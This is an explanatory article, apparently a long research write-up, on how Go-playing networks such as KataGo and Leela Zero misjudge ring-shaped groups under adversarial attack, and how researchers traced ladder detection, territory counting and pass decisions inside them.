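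The ring may not need to be complete. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in each it had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. They suspect that KataGo's network treats the two alike, because the network also misjudged an unfinished ring in a game that KataGo lost. A relay could still explain this if it passes counts across gaps where the stones are sure to connect. It would then count for whole groups rather than for chains, and a researcher testing it would need to know which gaps it crosses.

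### Two channels that respond to rings

Wang and colleagues also compared activations inside a KataGo network with 40 residual blocks on boards with a closed ring and nearly identical boards with a broken one. At layer 26, two channels that they label M4 and K15 differed clearly across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. When the ring was broken on both boards and they moved an unrelated stone, the two channels no longer stood out.

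When this network and a later version trained on ring positions received the same board, the same channels also differed between them. The two versions were similar up to about layer 11 and clearly diverged from about layer 21.

Layer 26 comes after roughly 50 convolutions, which is enough for a count to travel all the way round a ring of 50 stones. That fits a relay, but it would also fit any other judgement the network reaches late. A relay should also affect the ring's own stones most, whereas M4 and K15 change everywhere on the board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. That looks more like an estimate of who is winning. The difference was also fainter when the ring was alive anyway, as expected if the channels reflected the outcome, since misjudging a living ring would matter less. Wang and colleagues say that the channels may not be the root of the problem. They didn't report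 any patching, so it isn't known whether the channels affect KataGo's evaluation.

### A transformer makes the same mistake

If convolution causes the error, a network without convolutions might avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) with a *vision transformer*, a network that uses attention to combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer, without having to relay it from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

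Their transformer had 16 layers and was trained from scratch on its own games, using a recipe similar to KataGo's, so it couldn't have learned the error by imitating a convolutional network. With 32,768 simulations per move, its estimated rating was 3,877, comparable to the strongest professionals, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the two studies. It also won two of three games against professionals.

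Without further training, the original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 simulations per move. After additional training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. Pelrine also beat the transformer by capturing a ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board. They also mention that another group found ResTNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, more robust on ring positions than a similar convolutional network, though still vulnerable.

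Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the error, and suspect that self-play does. A program that only plays itself may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side's play challenges. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another architecture, would avoid the error.

The result is a serious problem for the literal version of Wu's hypothesis. If each layer of the transformer moved a count by only one stone, 16 layers couldn't carry it around the ring of 24 stones in the diagram. The two counts together could still cover 33 stones, so some double counting would be possible on that ring, but not on much larger ones. Attention could also combine the totals of longer stretches of stones, and it would overcount if those stretches overlapped and nothing recorded which liberties they shared. The transformer could therefore be making the same basic mistake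 in a different way. The two kinds of network may also fail for unrelated reasons, and win rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Training on rings

The other obvious remedy is to train on more rings. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions that Wu had selected by hand, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in the network's predictions for many of these positions, although some kinds were harder to learn. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against the new network when the network played without search, and none of 400 when it used search.

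Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and Tseng and colleagues repeated this against later versions. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence. Over nine rounds, they alternated between training a KataGo network to resist the current attacker and training the attacker to beat the new network. During the defence phases, 18% of the network's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The table gives the win rate of a ring-capturing adversary trained against each program.

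| Program attacked | Defence | Win rate at 4,096 simulations | Win rate at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions for 5 months | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions for a year | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring positions for 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Games against successive attackers | 59% | 42% |
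| Vision transformer | Attention instead of convolution | – | 78% |

The rows show that protection against one attack carries over poorly to the next. In February 2024, for example, Wu added positions from the attacker that had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network. That attacker won 3% of its games against the May 2024 network, but a new attacker with larger, more oblong rings won 75%. The rows aren't a fair ranking of the defences, because some attackers trained for much longer than others. Tseng and colleagues also didn't test the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024.

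They also trained a new attacker against the network from the nine rounds, starting from an early version of the adversary that didn't yet use rings. It still learned to capture rings, and won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

The successful attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Human players would find them all about equally easy to stop. The extra training seems more likely to have taught KataGo to recognise the particular kinds of ring it had seen than to keep track of which liberties or eyes it had already counted. If KataGo were keeping track, these variations should hardly matter.

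This is what we would expect if, as Wu argues, a correct method is hard to learn. But he also attributes the error to the rarity of rings, and rings were no longer rare in the nine-round experiment. Rarity can't be the full explanation, unless the network needs a much wider variety of rings and not just more of them. The experiment is also a limited test of what training could achieve, because it further trained a finished network at a tenth of KataGo's usual learning rate. A network trained on many kinds of ring from the beginning might have learned a different method.

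One attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where superko then prevented KataGo from capturing a stone back. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move. KataGo's input plane for moves that superko forbids covers only the current turn. To detect the danger before giving up the stones, the network would have had to predict that a later move would be illegal.

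### Following the count around the ring

To test Wu's hypothesis directly, a researcher could look for the count in the network's channels. They would need rings of many sizes, each paired with an opened version that has the same liberties, as in the diagrams, and would record the channels at the ring's stones after every block. If there is a relay, the value of some channel, or of some combination of channels that a probe can find, should level off on the open chain and keep rising on the ring. It should rise faster when the ring has more liberties and more slowly when it has more stones.

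Ring size provides a stricter test. A relay through only 20 convolutions reaches at most 20 stones in each direction, or 41 including the starting stone. On a ring of 60 stones, it would not count any liberty twice and might miss some. If the network overestimated these larger rings just as badly, a relay of that length couldn't be the reason.

A rising channel would still be only correlational evidence. It might represent a rising estimate that the group is safe, while some other process causes the error. To test this, the researcher could use patching to cut the relay at a single stone. In every block, the patch would set the channels that carry the count to the values they have at the end of an open chain, where nothing arrives from beyond. The rest of the ring would then work like an open chain, and each liberty could reach each stone by only one route. The estimate should fall to the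 correct number, and the network should predict that the ring is in danger.

If the network uses a relay, the same cut that corrects its count on a ring should make it undercount when applied to the middle of an open chain. The cut would separate the two halves, so the count at each stone would leave out the liberties on the other side.

If the hypothesis is right, a cut at any stone of the ring should change the evaluation, even at the stones farthest from g13, the point where the two boards in the diagram differ. If the network instead recognises the ring as a familiar or unfamiliar shape, a cut at a distant stone should make little difference. The hypothesis would be doubtful if no channel rose with depth, or if one did but cutting it left the evaluation unchanged.

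The result would be easier to interpret in KataGo, which has an extra output that estimates which player will own each point. This output would show directly whether the network predicts that the ring will survive, whereas the value head's estimate also depends on the rest of the board. Leela Zero has only the value head, but it is better for testing whether literal liberties are involved because it doesn't receive liberties as inputs.

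### One eye or none

Eyes would make a sharper test than liberties, because counting one eye twice is enough to make a dead group look alive. They also avoid the difficulty with KataGo's inputs, because those inputs don't include the number of eyes an unsettled group has.

Comparing rings that have one eye with rings that have none would help identify the error. If the network relays only a count of eyes around the ring, it should count a single eye again on the next lap and become confident that the group is alive. It should still judge a ring without eyes correctly, because there is no eye to count twice. If the network also rates rings without eyes as safe, it must be overcounting something else or making a different kind of mistake.

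Closing a ring can turn eyes that look false into real ones, as in Landman's exception. When Wu chose positions for KataGo's training, he varied the number of such eyes as well as the number of liberties. For this test, therefore, the eye should be real whether the ring is open or closed, so that breaking the ring elsewhere doesn't change the correct answer. The researcher could then run the cut at a stone far from the eye. If this sharply lowers the network's confidence that the ring will live, but the same patch has no such effect on an open group with two real eyes when applied at a point beyond both of them, the double-counted eye is the likely cause.

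Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, Du wrote that she hadn't looked into the attack in her own work on Leela Zero. One group in Redwood's research programme had studied a problem related to counting liberties, but "didn't get very far". She still thought it was probably not very hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

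## Ladders: the one task traced inside a strong Go network

Du traced part of how Leela Zero judges ladders, but nobody appears to have followed a liberty count through a strong Go network. The diagrams show the same ladder on two 9×9 boards. On both, Black began by playing d3, which put the white stone at c3 in atari.

```
    No breaker                 Breaker at g7
    a b c d e f g h i          a b c d e f g h i
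 9  . . . . . . X O .       9  . . . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . X O O X       8  . . . . . . . . .
 7  . . . . X O O X .       7  . . . . X O O . .
 6  . . . X O O X . .       6  . . . X O O X . .
 5  . . X O O X . . .       5  . . X O O X . . .
 4  . X O O X . . . .       4  . X O O X . . . .
 3  . X O X . . . . .       3  . X O X . . . . .
 2  . . X . . . . . .       2  . . X . . . . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . .       1  . . . . . . . . .
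```

White extends to c4 and has two liberties, c5 and d4. Black fills c5, White extends to d4, Black fills e4, and the ladder continues towards the upper right. Each white move gives the chain two liberties, and Black's reply reduces it to one. On the left, White has just reached the top edge at h9, where the chain has only one liberty, and Black captures all twelve stones by playing at i9.

On the right, White had a ladder breaker at g7 from the start. When White reaches f7, the chain joins that stone and has three liberties (f8, g8 and h7), so Black can't give atari on the next move. The chase has also left weaknesses among Black's stones. For example, a white stone at e3 would put d3 and e4 in atari at the same time. Starting a ladder that fails is therefore a serious mistake. Running from one that works is also a serious mistake, because every move adds to the stones that White will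 lose, so both players need to know the outcome before the chase begins.

A breaker doesn't have to be directly in White's path. If the white stone were at h6 instead of g7, White could run as far as g7, which would leave the black stone at g6 with one liberty. White could then capture that stone and escape. The stones that can decide a simple ladder lie in a diagonal band six points wide.

Playing out the forced moves shows whether a ladder works. The ladder on the left takes 23 moves, including the capture. Each further diagonal step takes four more, so the same ladder on a full-size board would take 63. A quicker method is to look along the band for the first stone that the chase would meet. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn claims that people use this shortcut for most ladders, but another strong player denied using it. The shortcut is less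 reliable when several stones lie in the band.

### Why programs found ladders hard

For a tree search, a ladder is a single line of play up to about 60 moves long. The search follows it only while the policy head gives the forced moves enough probability. If the search stops before it's clear whether the ladder works, the value head has to evaluate an unfinished ladder, and the policy head may learn the wrong move from the search.

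Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured how well their program, *ELF OpenGo*, handled ladders during training. They trained a network with 20 residual blocks on about 20 million self-play games. For the test, they collected 100 games with ladders from a server for Go programs, where they had entered an earlier version of their program. They took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections, which gave 800 positions.

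The rate of mistakes fluctuated a lot. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stayed the same, but it got worse after each cut in the learning rate and then recovered. The program still made mistakes late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally reduced them but didn't eliminate them. Yet the program was very strong. The earlier version had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, though its estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders.

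They suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise specific situations instead, but they didn't examine the network's activations to check. In its 2025 introduction, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* still uses ELF OpenGo's ladders as an example of the imperfections in such programs. Wang and colleagues also list ladders among known failures, but consider the problem solved in KataGo because ordinary code supplies the answer.

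A network that can't distinguish working ladders from failing ones can still follow a general policy about them. In MikeKyle's thread, a user called moha describes two such policies. One is to avoid ladders as dangerous, as players had reported ELF OpenGo doing. The other is to give every ladder move a high probability and rely on search to find which ones work, as players had reported Leela Zero doing. The second policy can succeed when the ladder starts at or near the current position. It works less well when the ladder would begin several moves later, because each position deep in the search tree gets only a few simulations.

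### One ladder, seven Leela Zero networks

An informal experiment supports this description of Leela Zero. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the forum user xela tested seven of the project's networks on two opening positions with the same ladder in the lower left. The ladder works in one position, but in the other the side under attack has stones in the opposite corner that break it. The table gives the policy head's probability for the move that starts the ladder, and how many simulations the search used on that move when the ladder was broken.

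| Network | Residual blocks | Probability when the ladder works | Probability when it is broken | Simulations on the broken ladder, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 |

Six of the seven policy heads gave the move almost the same probability whether or not the ladder worked. Only the 40-block network clearly distinguished the two positions without search.

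With search, the three smallest networks switched to other moves, but the three middle-sized ones still chose the broken ladder. Network 116's more confident policy gave the defender's escaping move a probability of only 6%, so the search tried it just 34 times, too few to discover the error. The search followed the ladder part of the way, reached a position that the value head still rated very good for the attacker, and stopped exploring the escape.

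xela suggested that a network with 20 blocks may not be big enough to assess the whole board. Reach can't be the reason, though. The nearest breaking stone is twelve points from the move that starts the ladder, and information can travel that far by the sixth block. Network 258 also came much later in the project than the others, so its advantage could come from more training as well as from its size.

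The two positions aren't a minimal pair either, because the stones in all three other corners have opposite colours. The 40-block network might have learned that a ladder towards a corner with enemy stones usually fails, without checking exactly where those stones are. Another user, Uberdude, suggested moving the breaking stones sideways, one point at a time, until the ladder works again. If the network checks the path, the probability should rise sharply when the ladder starts to work.

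A later network, number 266, could still misplay a ladder. A user called ez4u started with the working ladder and gave Black, who was under attack, a new breaker in the upper right. White's best reply was to deal with the ladder, but after 1.3 million simulations the search preferred a local reply that left the breaker effective. It had tried Black's escape only three times. A 15-block KataGo network, whose inputs include the ladder's outcome, handled the position within 252 simulations.

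### Fifty pairs of boards

Du studied the 40-block network without search. She generated 50 pairs of boards on which Black is chasing White in a ladder and it is Black's turn. One board in each pair has a single white stone that breaks the ladder, and the other doesn't. The pairs vary in where the ladder starts, how long it is so far and where the breaker is. For every board, she measured the log probability of the move that continues the ladder.

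| Board | Mean log probability | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Without a breaker | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| With a breaker | −3.375 | 3.4% |

The breaker lowers the move's log probability by 2.45 on average, which makes it about 12 times less likely. Du looked for the parts of the network that cause this difference.

In her patching experiments, she copied activations from the board with a breaker to the board without one. A score of 100% means the patch reproduces the breaker's whole effect on the log probability. Because the scale is logarithmic, a score of 50% corresponds to a probability of about 12%, well below the midpoint between 39.7% and 3.4%.

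Du first patched one channel at a time, at every layer (her word for a residual block). Of the 256 channels, 13 had an effect of less than 0.1%, and another 91 had one between 0.1% and 1%. She concluded that much of the network plays no part in the behaviour. But the other 152 channels had larger effects, so the circuit isn't small.

She then measured how much each layer directly affects the policy head, using the rewritten form of the network, in which every block adds its output to a running total. Layers before the tenth had almost no direct effect. Most of the middle layers contributed a little, although layers 17 and 24 appeared to contribute nothing, and the effect grew towards the end. This is some evidence that the rewriting describes the network well, because if each block replaced its input, only the last one could have had a direct effect.

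Some late layers had the opposite effect, making the network less confident in a ladder with no breaker. The GPT-2 study had found something similar. These parts may prevent overconfidence, but Du left the question open.

She decided against looking for the complete circuit because she thought the search would take too much computation, and that an enormous circuit whose parts had no clear meaning wouldn't be very informative. The GPT-2 study had searched among 156 components, whereas Leela Zero has 10,240 combinations of layer and channel.

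### Channel 118

Path patching between pairs of layers showed that roughly the first five layers had a very large effect on the output, but nearly all of it passed through later layers. Du therefore looked for something that the early layers produce and the later ones use.

Du found that most of it was in one channel, 118. Patching that channel in layers 0 to 4 scored 79.9%. This patch changes 1,805 numbers, or about one in every 2,000 that the residual blocks produce, and lowers the typical probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel, 244, scored 15.7% in the same layers, which corresponds to a probability of about 27%.

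The signal also forms very early. On one of Du's example boards, information from the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move. Channel 118 already differs dramatically between the boards with and without the breaker at layer 4, which is the fifth block because numbering starts at zero. The signal therefore appears almost as soon as the information can reach the ladder move, with another 35 blocks remaining before the output.

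Channel 118 seems to record whether there is a stone in the way of a possible ladder, whether or not anyone is playing one, and Du calls it a breaker indicator. Du tested the channel by moving one of the black stones so that there was no longer a ladder on the board. The policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same, which suggests that it doesn't record whether the ladder works. Some other part of the network, which Du didn't trace, must detect the ladder itself and combine the two pieces of information.

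A further patch could check this division of labour. On the board without a ladder, a researcher could insert the values that channel 118 has when there is a breaker. If later layers use the channel only to judge ladders, the policy should hardly change. A large change would mean that the channel has other uses too. This is quite possible, since a stone far along a diagonal can matter for many reasons.

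Du also tried to find out how the network produces the signal. She used path patching to work backwards from channel 118 and identified 154 important combinations of layer and channel.

| Layer | Channels that help form the signal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 |
| 1 | 58 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 18 |

These involve 89 different channels, because some appear in more than one layer. Together they scored 31.5%, about 40% of what patching channel 118 achieves. The list therefore misses most of the effect, even though it includes roughly one in seven of the combinations in these four layers. Du also didn't work out what the individual channels compute.

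The result for channel 118 applies to ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. As with ko, Leela Zero has to learn each of the four directions separately. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H, two participants in Redwood's research programme, found that each of the other directions appears to have a similar breaker indicator that is also early in the network and has a large effect.

Du used only two starting lengths, because the network judged both shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. She suspects that long ladders are too rare in training, since players almost never play them out. A fully general method shouldn't depend on how many moves of the ladder the players have already made. The network may therefore have a fairly general way to look for breakers but a much less general way to recognise ladders, or both may work well only on familiar positions.

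### Playing out the chase or scanning the diagonals

Du's experiments show where Leela Zero stores much of its information about breakers, but not how it computes that information. The network is unlikely to play out the ladder at one move per convolution. The breaker on Du's example board must be about eight points from the ladder move, and the chase would take roughly 30 moves to get that far, but the network has applied only 11 convolutions by the end of layer 4.

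It could in principle handle a full diagonal step of four moves in a single convolution, but then it would be doing much the same as a scan along the diagonal. A scan also more easily explains why channel 118 responds when there is no ladder, because a scan doesn't need a chase to follow. In MikeKyle's thread, moha suggested a rule of this kind, which compares the nearest stones on neighbouring diagonals, and guessed that it was close to the limit of what training could find.

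The early signal is also evidence against Tian and colleagues' suspicion that networks memorise specific situations, at least for Leela Zero and simple breakers. The ladders and breakers in Du's 50 pairs are in varied positions, and one channel, 118, accounts for most of the average difference. But the network could have memorised many local patterns that all feed into that channel, which would fit the large number of channels that help form the signal.

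Wu's experiments before KataGo show that convolutional networks can learn to judge ladders when trained directly on that task. He trained a network to mark every group the opponent could capture in a ladder, rather than to predict moves. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders up to about ten points long, close to the farthest that information could travel through the network. Near that limit, the network gave a working ladder a probability of perhaps 70% instead of more than 95%. It had particular trouble with stones near the edge of the six-point band.

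Wu then added a block designed to carry information along diagonals. It shifts each row of the board sideways by one point more than the row above, so that every diagonal becomes a column:

```
  1 2 3 4          1 2 3 4 . . .
  5 6 7 8    ->    . 5 6 7 8 . .
  9 a b c          . . 9 a b c .
  d e f g          . . . d e f g
```

Ordinary convolutions first give each point $i$ a value $v_i$ and a weight $w_i$. The block then computes a running average down each column,

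$$y_j = \frac{\sum_{i \le j} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i \le j} w_i},$$

and restores the board to its original shape. It repeats this to cover all four diagonal directions. If empty points have weights near zero, the average depends mainly on the stones along the diagonal, however far away they are. Wu also transformed the weights so that the first stones a ladder would hit could count for more than those behind them. With this block, the network judged ladders fairly accurately well beyond the reach of its convolutions.

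The block is a hand-built diagonal scan, so its success shows that such a scan provides enough information to judge many ladders, but not that Leela Zero learned one. Leela Zero's receptive field is, however, large enough for a scan across the whole board without a special block.

### Why predicting human moves teaches so little about ladders

A network that Wu trained with the diagonal block to predict human moves didn't learn ladders. The block lowered the prediction loss by about 0.015 nats after 5 million training steps and by slightly more than 0.010 after 12 million, but Wu couldn't tell what the network was using it for.

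He suspected that the games were the problem. Strong players usually start a ladder only when it works and run from one only when it fails. Once a ladder has begun, a network can therefore predict most of their moves without checking for a breaker. Good players avoid the positions that would show whether the network checks.

Wu next gave a network of four or five blocks a second output and trained it to predict moves and identify capturable groups at the same time. It learned to recognise many local captures, but not long ladders. It did much better on long ladders only when he gave the second task so much weight that the move predictions got worse. Supplying the outcome of ladders as an input worked best. Even then, the network sometimes ran from a ladder that its input marked as working, probably because human games contain few examples of that mistake.

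These results make it easier to interpret a larger study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024). (This Wu is not the author of KataGo.) The study compared two ten-block networks trained to predict moves from a million games between strong amateurs. One network used only convolutional blocks, while the other, a version of the hybrid network ResTNet, replaced three of the ten with transformer blocks.

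Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained an extra output on each to predict whether the chased side of a ladder could escape. They collected 1,655,000 ladders from the same source of games, with half of the ladders ending in escape, and tested the outputs on a separate set of 166,500. The convolutional network scored 59.15% and ResTNet scored 80.01%.

The convolutional network's ten blocks can carry information 20 points, more than the width of the board, so distance doesn't explain its low score. The score fits Wu's finding that training on human games does little to teach a network ladders. Similarly, Tomlin and colleagues' imitation network often played ladders badly, and their probes could identify ladder moves more easily in ELF OpenGo, which had learned from self-play.

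The 59% figure is hard to interpret because it counts uncertain answers as wrong. The extra output gives a number, where 1 means escape and −1 means capture, and any answer between −0.5 and 0.5 is marked wrong. Always answering "escape" would score 50%, but an output that always had the correct sign and stayed within that range would score zero.

Self-play should provide better training examples, as Wu expected, because weak early versions start bad ladders and lose games as a result. But these examples may become rare as the program improves. xela found that some networks gave the first running move in a working ladder a very low probability, but once the run had started, their top choice was often to continue. Stronger versions rarely start running when they shouldn't, so the networks may have learned to treat a ladder already under way as a sign that running is right.

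### Finding the rule behind channel 118

The two boards in each of Du's pairs differ by one white stone, so several simple rules would give the same results. Channel 118 might respond to any stone in the band, to any white stone, or only to a white stone that the chase would reach first. A few more boards could distinguish these possibilities. The table uses the points in the diagrams at the start of this section, with the ladder beginning in the lower left of a full-size board.

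| Extra stones | Does the ladder work? | Is there a white stone in the band? | First stone on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | None |
| White at h8 | No | Yes | White |
| Black at g7 | Yes | No | Black |
| Black at g7, White at h8 | Yes | Yes | Black |

On the last board, White runs into the black stone at g7 before reaching the stone at h8. When White plays at f7, the chain has only one liberty and Black captures it at f8. A channel that detects any white stone in the band should respond as it does on the second board, while one that detects the first stone White reaches should respond as if there were no breaker. The researcher would have to rotate the boards by 180 degrees, because channel 118 responds to ladders running the other way.

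Moving the white stone sideways, as Uberdude suggested, would test the width of the band. A precise detector should respond to breakers in all six diagonals but not to stones just outside them. Results from Wu's ladder networks suggest that Leela Zero may be less reliable near the edges. If so, the policy should make the same mistakes as channel 118, and correcting the channel with a patch should also correct the policy.

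To learn how the signal travels, a researcher could copy the activations of a few channels from the board with a breaker to the board without one, at points halfway between the breaker and the ladder and in the layers where information from the breaker first arrives there. They would then check whether channel 118 responds in later layers. If the same few channels work for breakers at many distances, they probably carry a general signal along the diagonal, and their weights should show how one convolution passes it to the next. If each distance needs different channels, the network more likely relies on separate patterns, which would help explain why Du's 154 combinations recovered so little of the effect.

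## Counting territory and deciding when to pass

Only the stones in one diagonal band can decide a simple ladder, but every point on the board can affect the score. Under area scoring, a program finds the winner in three steps:

1. It picks an empty point and flood-fills outwards through neighbouring empty points, just as it would trace a chain, until it has the whole empty region.
2. It checks which stones touch the region. If they all have one colour, every point in the region belongs to that player. Otherwise the region counts for nobody.
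3. It repeats this for every region, adds each player's stones to her empty points and compares the difference with komi.

Let $o(p)$ be $+1$ if point $p$ belongs to Black, $-1$ if it belongs to White and 0 if it belongs to neither. With a komi of $k$, Black wins if

$$\sum_p o(p) > k.$$

On the 9×9 board below, the borders are closed and Black is to move. White has a single doomed stone at a1.

```
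    a b c d e f g h i
 9  . . . . X O . . .
 8  . X . . X O . . .
 7  . . . . X O . . .
 6  . . . . X O . . .
 5  X X X X X O O O O
 4  . . . . X O . . .
 3  . . . . X O . . .
 2  . X . . X O . . .
 1  O . . . X O . . .
```

If both players passed now, the stone at a1 would make all 14 empty points in the lower left neutral. Black would have 30 points and White 37, so with a komi of 7.5 White would win by 14.5. If Black captures the stone before passing, the score is 45 to 36 and Black wins by 1.5. The extra moves don't lower Black's score, because a stone in one's own territory counts as much as the empty point it fills.

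The flood fill is easier for a network here than in liberty counting. Each empty point only needs to know whether it can reach a black stone and whether it can reach a white one. For Black, set $r(p)$ to 1 at black stones and 0 everywhere else, then update every empty point repeatedly with

$$r_{n+1}(p) = \max\big(r_n(p),\ r_n(q_1), \dots, r_n(q_4)\big),$$

where $q_1$ to $q_4$ are its neighbours. Because the rule takes a maximum, a ring of empty points causes no double counting. The relay takes as many steps as the longest path it has to cover, which is six from a1 to d4.

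Adding up the board is harder with short-range convolutions. A 3×3 convolution can add nine points, but repeating it counts some points many more times than others because the patches overlap. A network could avoid this by moving values one column at a time while keeping a running total, then doing the same with the rows. Collecting the total in one corner of a full-size board this way takes 36 convolutions. Leela Zero doesn't need to do this, because the layers at the end of both heads connect to every point. Its residual blocks could produce a map of which player owns each point, and the value head could add it up.

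### Checkerboards in the value head

The value head first combines the 256 channels into a single 19×19 array, $V$. It then computes

$$v = \tanh\Big(c + \sum_j u_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b_j + \sum_p w_{jp}V(p)\big)\Big),$$

where $j$ runs over the 256 hidden units. If $V$ were an ownership map and the head simply added it up, each unit that mattered would have roughly equal weights $w_{jp}$ at every point.

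Du found a different pattern in the weights. Only 55 of the 256 hidden units matter. Six of them raise the final value and 49 lower it, while the other 201 units have output weights below one ten-millionth. The input weights of both kinds of unit form checkerboards, offset from each other by one column, so evidence that the player to move is winning comes from roughly half of the points and evidence that she is losing comes from the other half.

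Du left the pattern unexplained. Leela Zero has no convolutions that skip points, which researchers have identified as the cause of the checkerboards common in image networks. One possible reason is that a ReLU follows the step that produces $V$, as in AlphaGo Zero. The array can't hold negative numbers, so alternating points would let it carry both positive and negative evidence. To line up a checkerboard with fixed weights, the network also needs information about each point's column, which it can get only from the edges of the board.

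The weights don't show where the addition happens. The residual blocks may already have computed who is winning and copied the result across the board, or $V$ may represent each area separately. A finished board with Black on the left and White on the right could distinguish these cases. A copied result should produce the same checkerboard on both sides, whereas local territory should activate one set of points on the left and the other set on the right.

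### The top edge and the pass move

A pass doesn't correspond to any point on the board, so the network has to store information about it somewhere else. Du found that Leela Zero uses the top edge. One of the policy head's two arrays is shifted down one row relative to the board to make room.

| Row of the array | Shifted array | Unshifted array |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Information about passing | Moves on the top row |
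| Second | Moves on the top row | Moves on the second row |
| Bottom | Moves on the second row from the bottom | Moves on the bottom row |

The last layer moves the shifted scores back to their proper places and computes the score for passing mainly from the top row. The bottom row of the board doesn't fit into the shifted array, so the scores for moves there come from the other array.

The unshifted array also contributes weakly to the pass score, and its third row from the bottom contributes more than the rest. The network should therefore give passing a higher probability on a board where it favours moves on that row than on the same board rotated. Du constructed an artificial position of this kind and compared its four rotations, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. The network's preferences among ordinary moves were essentially the same on all four, but it gave passing two to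 three times as high a probability on the predicted rotation as on the others.

This is good evidence that Du interpreted the last layer correctly, since there is no other obvious reason to expect the difference. It doesn't explain how the network decides that a game is over, or how that decision reaches the top edge. Du also wondered why the network doesn't use the corners, where players play even less often. Other edges are often active too, and she suspected that some of that activity relates to the value head.

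### Territory in a network that only predicted moves

Before KataGo, Wu found channels resembling territory in a network trained only to predict human moves. He had given its policy head 16 extra channels for global pooling, so that distant events could influence local moves.

Wu could interpret most of these channels when he looked at them before the pooling step. One was active in areas controlled by the player to move and another in areas controlled by the opponent. One marked ko fights that were worth something. The other 13 responded to the stage of the game, the latest moves or areas where a move was urgent.

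The ko channel affected the network's play. After a ko capture, the network suggested distant *ko threats*, which are moves the opponent must answer, allowing the player to retake the ko afterwards. It stopped suggesting them when there was no ko. In a later network, the territory channel marked a white group in one corner as dead, although literal scoring would have counted its stones for White. The channel therefore seems to represent who is likely to own an area eventually.

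The network had never received a score or a game result in training. Wu suggests that predicting moves already produces features that a value head can use, which would help explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from training one network on both moves and results. But he relied on pictures of selected positions, which he interpreted using his skill as a strong player, and didn't compare the channels with exact labels. Leela Zero also has no pooling layers that would make the same maps useful.

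### How KataGo can add up the board

Pooling made Wu's later networks stronger. Two 12-block networks without pooling rated nearly 80 Elo points below a version with it when each used 400 simulations per move. KataGo computes the score for passing directly from the pooled values, so it doesn't need to reserve an edge for that move.

KataGo plays on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, so an average alone doesn't determine the score. Let $b$ be the width of the board and $m$ the mean of a channel. Wu gives the value head three pooled numbers for each channel:

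$$m, \qquad \frac{(b-14)\,m}{10}, \qquad \frac{\big((b-14)^2-10\big)\,m}{100}.$$

If the channel is an ownership map, its total is $b^2 m$. Multiplying the three numbers by 206, 280 and 100 respectively and adding the results gives this total exactly, so the next layer can recover it on a board of any size.

The training target for KataGo's ownership output is 1 if a player owns the point at the end of the game, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it. Wu explains that this helps because the result of a game alone doesn't show which part of the board caused a loss. If a program loses after misjudging one corner, the ownership target locates the error there. In his two-day training runs, removing the ownership and score targets lowered the program's rating by 190 Elo points, more than removing any of the other five components he tested.

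The ownership output and the predicted result both depend on the same channels in the value head. KataGo therefore has everything it needs for an exact count, but it doesn't have to calculate the result by adding up its ownership map. It doesn't seem to count exactly. Usually every point has an owner at the end, so the difference between the players' totals on a 19×19 board is odd. An exact count would get this right automatically, but Wu says that the odd–even pattern is very hard for a network to learn, and KataGo receives it as an input.

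### Endgames decided by half a point

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) measured how accurately KataGo judges small differences in score. They used 22 endgame puzzles from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. In each puzzle, most of the board is settled and White can win by half a point with perfect play. An exact solver splits each position into independent areas, analyses them separately and combines the results to find every winning move.

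They tested a weak KataGo network with six blocks and a strong one with 18. Besides the original puzzles, they used versions with clearer borders between the areas, positions from the solver's perfect games, and smaller endgames derived from one of the puzzles. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose an optimal move, averaged over five runs.

| Test set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
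|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
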